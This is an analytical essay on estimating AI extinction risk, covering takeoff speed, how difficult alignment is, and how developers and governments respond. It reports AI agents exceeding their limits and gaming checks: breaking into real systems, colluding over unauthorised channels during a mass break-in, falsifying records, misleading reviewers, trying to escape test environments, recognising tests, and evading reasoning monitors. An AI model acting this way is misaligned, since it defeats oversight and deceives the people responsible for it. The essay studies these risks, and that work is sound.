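| Driven by AI | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Many companies automate their research, but progress barely accelerates |

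The terms for the last property add to the confusion because people use them differently. Two economists found, in a note published by METR (2026), that some people call any feedback from AI to AI research "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for growth that needs no humans. "Intelligence explosion" also has different meanings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AI compressing years of progress into months or less, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time.

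To estimate takeoff speed, we need to define when takeoff starts and finishes. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's, measured the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. For extinction risk, it is more useful to start with AI that can do all AI research and finish with AI that is far better than the best humans at strategy, hacking and science. In the examples below, a takeoff is fast if it takes less than a year to get from the second starting point to the second finish.

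### The feedback model

The case for a fast takeoff rests mainly on AI doing AI research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, on the chips it already has, and those researchers then improve the software again. In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that this cycle could be especially fast because it doesn't require manufacturing anything.

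However, good ideas tend to become harder to find. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called *r*. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software quality (how much research the same chips can do) doubles *r* times.

*With r = 1.2, one doubling of quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2) = 1.78.*
*Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the last, but the AI researchers work twice as fast.*
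*Time compared with the last doubling = 1.78 / 2 = 0.89.*

With *r* = 0.8, the factor is 2^(1/0.8) = 2.38, and each doubling takes 2.38 / 2 = 1.19 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
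|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1.6 months | 0.3 months | 1.7 years |

The model assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed but doesn't slow the research, and that *r* never changes. The last assumption has to fail eventually, because a constant *r* of 1.2 would produce infinitely many doublings within 55 months.

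An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because automation could greatly enlarge the research workforce at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight, every time in the table would be a tenth as long, and software would improve a thousandfold in 15 months even with *r* = 0.8. The speedup would be smaller if the additional researchers duplicated one another's work or had to wait for chips.

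Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived these from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it.

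That date is sensitive to *r*. If software efficiency starts by tripling each year, progress in the simple model reaches a tenfold pace in 1.7 years with *r* = 1.9 and in 4.9 years with *r* = 1.2. A sudden increase in research effort would shorten both times. The uncertainty about *r* is wider than the range of central estimates, and the historical data come from human researchers. Davidson worked on both the Forethought report and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

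### What could hold the loop back

AI research requires chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, but nobody knows how much further better methods would let them extrapolate. An attempt to measure how well extra labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

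Training time is another constraint. With *r* = 1.9, the tenth doubling in the table takes about nine days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. No one has shown that either approach works at the speeds the takeoff model implies.

Work that AI does badly could also limit progress. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and making it a hundred times cheaper raises efficiency by a factor of 1.98. Improving that stage alone can never more than double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", which end unless AI starts to improve the other stage too.

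Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to a robot that picks only the low apples. One METR test fits this comparison. Contributors had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast over 82 steps. METR then gave six AI models that faster version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further. The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. But the easy gains had largely gone by then, and human progress at that stage was expensive too, costing very roughly $2,500 for each 1% of additional speed by METR's estimate.

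A shortage of data might make the acceleration uneven. AI agents can test a change to a program within minutes and learn from the result, while a biology experiment may take weeks. AI could therefore improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and AI research but slowly at work that is harder to check. This unevenness would reduce the danger if taking over requires political judgement or laboratory skill. It would reduce the danger much less if hacking is enough, because a program can often check whether a break-in worked.

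These constraints may not prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which AI automates both software and hardware research, and fast enough automation makes up for the tasks AI cannot do. Better AI can also bring in money for more chips and data. These feedback loops are slower because companies have to build factories and data centres.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI already does much of the work of building AI. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was also doing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Willison (2026) highlighted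 an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise at the end came from early access to GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much companies use AI, and progress could rise by much less. A company may merge more code without learning more about how to build a better model, and may spend more on agents because they have become useful or because its budget has grown. Measures of research judgement are more relevant to progress. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of the research decisions that Anthropic compared, up from 50% for its 2025 models. GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

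Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They set the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs roughly tripled. They also estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

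The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining.

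Small changes to the inputs can strengthen or reverse this conclusion. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold speed-up would mean a gain of only 4% per point. But if the return to research is 1.9, the top of the range from Ho and Whitfill, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, slightly below the estimated gain of 9%. That 9% is also an average over a period when the gain was probably rising. If the gain was 4% for each of the first eight points and 14% for each of the last eight, the total would still be about fourfold, and the latest models would be close to the 15% threshold.

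In METR's note, the two economists write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same data differently.

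### From evidence to a probability

Forecasts of automation and forecasts of acceleration are about different events. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of over 60% that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Clark's figure is compatible with either of the others, since fully automated research might still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of chips. The 2025 forecasts also predate most of the evidence from inside the companies. A November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

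A forecaster can estimate how likely a fast takeoff is with her own short chain of probabilities. The numbers here are illustrative and are all conditional on AI becoming able to do all AI research before the deadline.

| Question, assuming the earlier answers are yes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Does *r* stay above 1 for long enough to matter? | 0.7 |
| Do chips, experiments and training times leave room for a takeoff of less than a year? | 0.5 |
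| Do the gains spread from easily checked work to the abilities a takeover needs? | 0.7 |

The product is 0.245. A takeoff could also be fast without an *r* above 1, for example because automation suddenly enlarges the research workforce. If that has a 10% chance in the remaining cases, it adds 0.755 × 0.1 = 0.076, and the total is about 32%. Someone who thinks experiments are the main constraint might change the 0.5 to 0.1. Her total would be 0.049 + 0.951 × 0.1, or about 14%, most of it from the second route, so she should check whether a shortage of chips for experiments would block that route as well.

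### Where speed belongs in the estimate

Takeoff speed is a common cause of several later outcomes, so a forecaster should estimate it before them.

| Later question | How a fast takeoff makes the answer worse | What could offset this |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI aligned? | Researchers have less time to study failures, and may lose the expertise to find them as AI takes over their work | AI can also speed up safety research |
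| Do governments respond in time? | Laws, inspections and treaties still take months or years | Governments can prepare emergency powers and agreements in advance |
| Does defence hold? | AI can speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine, but people must still manufacture and distribute the vaccine | In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find and repair faults as quickly as attackers find them |

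The entry on safety research is the most disputed. If AI systems can do reliable alignment research, a month of takeoff might produce as much of it as several years do now, so calendar time would be a poor measure of how prepared people are. But this requires trusting systems whose alignment is in question. A misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass on its goals or hide faults from the people checking the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

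Takeoff speed can also change who holds power. Laws and rival institutions restrain a company or a state only while it cannot vastly outthink and outperform them. During a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Such a war could kill people even if no AI were misaligned.

To include these effects, the forecaster divides the futures by speed and answers the later questions separately for each group:

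*P(extinction) = P(fast) × P(extinction given fast) + P(slow) × P(extinction given slow)*

Here, P(fast) and P(slow) are the probabilities that a dangerous system both arrives and has a fast or slow takeoff. If other uses of AI could still kill everyone, futures without a dangerous system need a separate term. A forecaster who instead gives alignment, governance and defence one probability each, based on an average takeoff, misses the futures in which all three fail because there was too little time.

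Governments can also affect takeoff speed. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause automated research in particular data centres. A forecaster who has already lowered P(fast) because she expects such limits should not also use them to lower her estimate of the probability of extinction given a fast takeoff.

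### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Some argue that a slow takeoff is safer because people could learn from early failures. Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones, and they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. If years pass between the first serious incidents and the most capable systems, developers can recall products, researchers can study what went wrong, and governments can agree on rules. People would also have other AI systems of similar ability to help contain a dangerous one.

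But extra time also lets more companies and states build dangerous systems, and some will be careless. A slow takeoff that spreads the technology widely could therefore involve more chances of disaster than a fast one led by a single cautious developer, although safety in the fast one would depend heavily on that developer being right.

Carlsmith gives other reasons why people might waste the time. Training a system not to lie may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect, which would hide the problem without fixing it. A system aware enough to see the benefits of power may also be almost aware enough to avoid getting caught, so the period of obvious misbehaviour could be short even if capabilities rise gradually. People may also understand a danger and carry on anyway. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the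 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. If most of the strongest AI systems seek power in unintended ways while running much of the economy, humans could lose control without any sudden jump in capabilities.

Most of these objections explain why extra time wouldn't help, so they weaken the case for slow takeoff more than they reverse it. How much speed matters depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training produces safe systems, even a fast takeoff may go well. If alignment would take a century to solve, stretching the takeoff from one year to five helps only if people use the time to stop development. Speed matters most if researchers could solve alignment in a few more years.

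## Turning evidence on alignment difficulty into a probability

To judge whether a few more years would be enough, a forecaster has to estimate how far researchers are from a solution to alignment. "How hard is alignment?" is too vague to have a probability. She can replace it with four narrower questions, each of which assumes that somebody is able to build a dangerous system:

- Can anyone build an aligned system of the same ability in time?
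- How much extra would that cost, in money, delay or usefulness?
- If a system is misaligned, would its developers notice before it does great harm?
- Would a misaligned system seek power on a large scale?

Carlsmith's third premise combines the questions about possibility and cost, and his fourth combines the other two with the decision to deploy. The four questions are worth separating because evidence on one may be of little help in answering another. For example, a laboratory can learn how to train deception out of a small model without learning whether it would detect deception in a large one.

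Training a model to be more aligned can also make it less usable. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of that model, one of them with exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and tests showed only a small loss of alignment, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks dropping the exercises was a mistake.

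### A scale instead of "solved or unsolved"

A forecaster can spread her probability over several levels of alignment difficulty rather than judge whether alignment is solved. Nobody can say at what point it would count as solved, since methods that are good enough for a chatbot may fail on a system that plans for months, and "unsolved" covers both a problem that needs two more years of work and one that needs a century. The starting probabilities here are illustrative.

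| Level | What it means | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | Ordinary training produces aligned systems, even far above human ability | 25% |
| Extra effort | Known methods work if developers accept more cost, delay or inconvenience | 35% |
| Visible failure | Known methods fail on stronger systems, and tests expose the failure | 25% |
| Hidden failure | Known methods fail, but the systems behave well whenever anyone checks | 15% |

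In the calculations that follow, alignment is "hard" if known methods fail, whether visibly or not, so "hard" starts at 40%.

Each level also calls for a different remedy. Regulation helps most if known methods work but require more resources than some developers want to commit. More time helps most if failures are visible, because researchers can study them. If failures stay hidden, people may not know that they need regulation or more time.

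### Why alignment might be hard

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network. Instead, they reward behaviour, and training strengthens whatever produces it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes two ways this can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they intended. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later. An assistant might learn to seek its supervisor's approval instead of doing good work, and nobody could tell the difference until it found a way to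 fool the supervisor.

Faulty goals are more dangerous if power helps a system achieve them, as the instrumental convergence hypothesis holds. Carlsmith notes that a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not oppose the cleanup.

The third argument is about testing. If a system has goals that its developers would want to correct, and knows they are testing it, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Developers would then see good behaviour from both an aligned system and a patient misaligned one.

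Soares and Yudkowsky hold the strongest version of this view, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also think that alignment is probably hard.

In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, including a harmful case outside the laboratory. A system for screening patients used the cost of their care as a measure of how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than they were. Examples of goal misgeneralisation were few and open to interpretation, and there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI. Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She also interviewed six researchers who already worked on existential risk, and several said that experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern.

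There is now more evidence that alignment is difficult. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, notes that in staged tests, models have concealed abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. However, no study has shown that a released model has a lasting goal incompatible with human control.

### Reasons to expect an easier problem

Current AI systems mostly do what people ask. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no case as severe as the four it already knew about. The size of that search provides limited reassurance, because few of the transcripts can have involved a model with both a reason and an opportunity to attack a real system.

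Optimists also expect developers to correct faults gradually. Anthropic measured how often its models tried to break out of a restricted test environment when they could not finish a task honestly. Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 56% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 48%, Opus 4.8 in 35% and Opus 5 in 15%. Progress was uneven, with Mythos 5 trying in 59% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none.

Pessimists sometimes compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith points out that the comparison is imperfect because people control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

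Another hope is that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, so that safety keeps up with capabilities. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad and Garfinkel gave the most optimistic answers about alignment. Anthropic takes a middle position. It believes current training can probably fix the particular faults behind its incidents, but it calls the alignment of extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem.

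### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will deceive people when deception would help it, and the model passes. For illustration, assume the probability of passing is 90% if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard.

*P(hard and pass) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24*
*P(easy and pass) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54*
*P(hard given pass) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.54) = 0.31*

The pass lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 31%. If systems can recognise tests, they may pass 85% of the time even when alignment is hard. A pass would then lower the probability only to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.54) = 39%.

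| Do systems recognise the test? | Pass rate if easy | Pass rate if hard | "Hard" after a pass | "Hard" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90% | 60% | 31% | 73% |
| Equally likely either way | 90% | 72.5% | 35% | 65% |
| Yes | 90% | 85% | 39% | 50% |

A failure moves the estimate further than a pass in every row, because failures are rarer.

The next table spreads the probability over four levels of difficulty instead of two. Its pass rates still average 90% over the two easy levels and 60% over the two hard ones.

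| Level | Before the test | Pass rate | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 25% | 97% | 31.1% |
| Extra effort | 35% | 85% | 38.1% |
| Visible failure | 25% | 45% | 14.4% |
| Hidden failure | 15% | 85% | 16.3% |

The probability of "hard" falls to 31% again, but only because visible failure becomes less likely. Hidden failure becomes slightly more likely, because a system with hidden faults passes more often than the average system (85% against 78%). The result should therefore give almost no reassurance to someone who worries mainly about deception.

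Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed the situation was real. If so, a well-aligned model could fail such a test more than 10% of the time, and a failure would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

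### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can do alignment research. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and one of the tests was hidden from them.

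The best methods improved the models on that unseen test for all ten failures, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven in favour of the automated researchers, because the 28 human researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

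Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what AI companies would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, while the version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%.

These results are fairly good evidence that developers can fix failures they already know how to measure, perhaps cheaply, since an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour and a human one $150. But there were signs that the fixes made the models less useful. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 points in half of them, although each drop was within the margin of error.

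The experiment is much weaker evidence about hidden failure, since the agents need a score to improve. It did not test whether the gains survive heavy training on other tasks, and some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent only retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer of its plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the results.

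Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) distinguishes the problem of keeping alignment research in step with AI progress from that of overseeing models smarter than people. The August experiment is mainly evidence about the first problem.

### Can developers still read a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for bad intentions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on both measures on difficult problems.

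*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a different result for easy problems. It covers 16 leading models on tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence and solving school mathematics problems. The written steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models, but over 90% of the time on the mathematics problems for R1, which its developer had trained specifically to reason. The two studies are compatible, because a model may need to write down its working on a hard problem but not on an easy one.

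GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI concluded that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but it based this mostly on tests in which it had told them to try. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and it found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

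OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies take the technique further, people may eventually be unable to read any of their models' reasoning.

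Readable reasoning can also mislead. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later showed the transcript to one of its monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Less readable reasoning makes developers less likely to notice a failure and less able to tell whether a model passed a test because it recognised that it was being tested. A forecaster who loses access to the reasoning should therefore raise her assumed pass rate for the hard case from 60% towards 85%. Less readable reasoning does not by itself make "hard" more probable, because an aligned model could be just as difficult to read.

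### The incidents of 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started a security test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, largely about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

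Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

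On a small scale, the agents behaved much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They sought unauthorised access and information to help them achieve a narrow goal. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This behaviour is strong evidence that a system may break rules to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that systems aim for lasting control.

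The incident also suggests that developers might not notice such problems. OpenAI reported, in an account Greenblatt cites, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Anthropic's pre-release checks also failed to reveal the faults behind its own incidents.

Some evidence suggests that better training would have helped. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A Claude model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. If such habits come mostly from badly designed training tasks, developers can reduce them by fixing the tasks, which fits the "extra effort" level.

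To update on an incident, the forecaster estimates how likely an incident this serious would be by mid-2026 at each level of alignment difficulty. The likelihoods are illustrative, and the first column carries over the probabilities from the passed test.

| Level | After the passed test | Chance of such an incident | After the incident too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 31.1% | 10% | 9% |
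| Extra effort | 38.1% | 40% | 43% |
| Visible failure | 14.4% | 60% | 25% |
| Hidden failure | 16.3% | 50% | 23% |

The probability of "hard" rises from 31% to 48%. The incident is mostly evidence against the idea that ordinary training is enough. It does little to distinguish a problem developers could fix with more care from one they can't yet fix, because such an incident is fairly likely in both cases.

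### From present models to stronger ones

The systems that could cause extinction don't exist yet, so all of this evidence comes from weaker ones. The automated researchers' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had trained. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, a model 4.7 times larger needs about 22 (4.7²) times as much compute to train. If training compute grows fivefold each year, that increase takes about two years. This is useful evidence about scale, but most of the models in the experiment were tiny compared with those of leading companies.

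Greater ability can also bring new kinds of failure. One researcher told Hadshar that nobody had seen an AI misinterpret its goals at a very abstract level, since none could yet reason at that level. Hadshar also cites an experiment with faulty reward rules, in which more capable agents departed further from what their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. Steady improvement across several generations of models would not rule out a sudden departure like that.

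Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a test of one agent may be weak evidence about how thousands would behave in a company. It is also impossible to safely test what a model would do with a real chance to take over the world.

A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the chance that a result carries over. Suppose that chance is 50%, and that when a result doesn't carry over, a present model passes 90% of the time whether stronger ones are easy or hard to align. The pass rate in the hard case becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. A pass then lowers the probability of "hard" from 40% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.54) = 36%, instead of 31%. Similarly, a fault in today's models shouldn't raise her estimate much if developers will have fixed it before dangerous systems arrive.

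### Why several studies can count as one

If a model passes three tests and the results are independent, each pass multiplies the odds of "hard" by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. The odds fall from 0.667 to 0.198, and the probability falls from 40% to 16%.

But three tests of one model are not independent. The model's behaviour in all three comes from the same training, and if it can recognise one test, it can probably recognise the others. Suppose that after passing the first test, the model has a 98% chance of passing each later test if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Three passes then lower the probability that alignment is hard only to 27%, so the second and third tests together add less evidence than the first.

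The same caution applies to bad news. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI amount to far fewer than 1,200 separate observations, because one internal model accounted for most of the activity, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%, and the agents influenced each other. METR's report and Greenblatt's summary describe the same investigation. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests that one outside partner had built with the same setup mistake.

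Studies can also share people and tools. An earlier experiment on automatic repairs, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme as the August study, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a matching result from a rival laboratory would be. In the August study, Claude models did the research, invented the scenarios for one of the main checks and graded the answers. Any blind spot these models share could affect all three stages.

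### From the scale to a probability

The last step is to answer the remaining questions at each level. The weights below already account for the passed test and the incident, and the other numbers are again illustrative. "Built" means that somebody builds a dangerous, misaligned system, either because they can't build an aligned one or because they won't accept the extra burden of doing so.

| Level | Weight | Built | Developers don't notice | Seeks power on a large scale | Contribution |
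|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 9% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Extra effort | 43% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Visible failure | 25% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Hidden failure | 23% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.3% |

The total is a 16% probability that, once somebody can build a dangerous system, a misaligned one escapes its developers' notice and seeks power on a large scale. It excludes cases where developers notice a fault and carry on anyway, because those depend on how institutions behave. With the starting weights of 25%, 35%, 25% and 15%, the total would have been 12%. Updating on the passed test alone would have lowered that only to 11.5%, because more than half of the risk comes from hidden failure, which passing the test did not make less likely.

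These answers assume a slow takeoff. In a fast one, developers might miss 70% of faults instead of 40%, and more of them might skip precautions that take extra effort. Changing 0.4 to 0.7 in the first three rows, and 0.3 to 0.5 in the "extra effort" row, raises the total from 16% to 24%.

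## Estimating how developers and governments will respond

The alignment estimate did not cover what people do once they notice a dangerous fault. If we drop its column for faults that developers fail to notice, its illustrative numbers give a 27% probability that somebody builds a misaligned system that would seek power on a large scale, or 31% in a fast takeoff. The next step is to estimate how likely people are to stop such a system.

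In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A forecaster can agree and still assign probabilities to those choices.

A response is adequate if no such system ever gets into a position to take over. People can delay the system until they know how to align it, restrict who may build it and what it may control, or correct it by retraining it or shutting it down. A treaty that takes effect a month after takeover becomes possible is a failure, however good its terms. The response has four steps:

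- Noticing: people with the power to act recognise that systems of this kind are dangerous, even if they haven't found the fault in a particular one.
- Agreeing: enough of them settle on a measure that would work.
- Acting in time: they put it into effect before takeover is possible.
- Being obeyed: every developer able to build such a system complies or has no way to defy the measure.

The last step gets harder as the number of developers grows, because one that refuses may be enough for disaster.

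### Why the careful may lose

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to finish or skip their safety tests. Reaching the market first is worth 10 to a company, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. Each company that skips its tests adds two percentage points to the probability of a disaster, which would be worth −100 to each company.

| | The other company tests | The other company skips |
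|---|---|---|
| Value to a company that tests | 5 | −2 |
| Value to a company that skips | 8 | 1 |

Each company does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and each ends up with 1 instead of 5. The table also leaves out the harm to everyone else, which neither company has to pay for. A fine of more than 3 for skipping would make testing the better choice in both columns.

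Carlsmith warns against reading too much into such models. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet regulation, legal liability and market forces have prevented a race to the bottom on safety. Unsafe products can also be expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But liability only deters companies that expect to be around to pay, so it can discourage the smaller accidents that might come before a takeover but not extinction itself.

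Useful systems are also hard to give up. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. These chimpanzees can design vaccines and help politicians win elections, but they might seize power if they got the chance. Politicians who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it, so somebody would probably use them even if everyone noticed the danger.

### What warning shots can do

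A warning shot is a visible but recoverable AI failure that shows a larger danger. Ideally, people respond to it while systems are still weak, but they may carry on as before or train away only the visible misbehaviour.

The July break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed partly tested this, and they got people's attention. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,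 2026).

Congress has been slower to agree on what a federal law should contain, and AP found no consensus in early December, nearly five months after the break-in. Some of the concern about data centres is about electricity prices, so the exit poll overstates support for measures against AI takeover.

### Four historical comparisons

| Danger | What people did | What it shares with AI | How it differs |
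|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Emissions remain a problem decades after scientists reached a consensus | The activity is profitable, many actors take part, and most of the harm falls on others | The harm is slow and hard to trace to one emitter, whereas an AI disaster could quickly reach the people who caused it |
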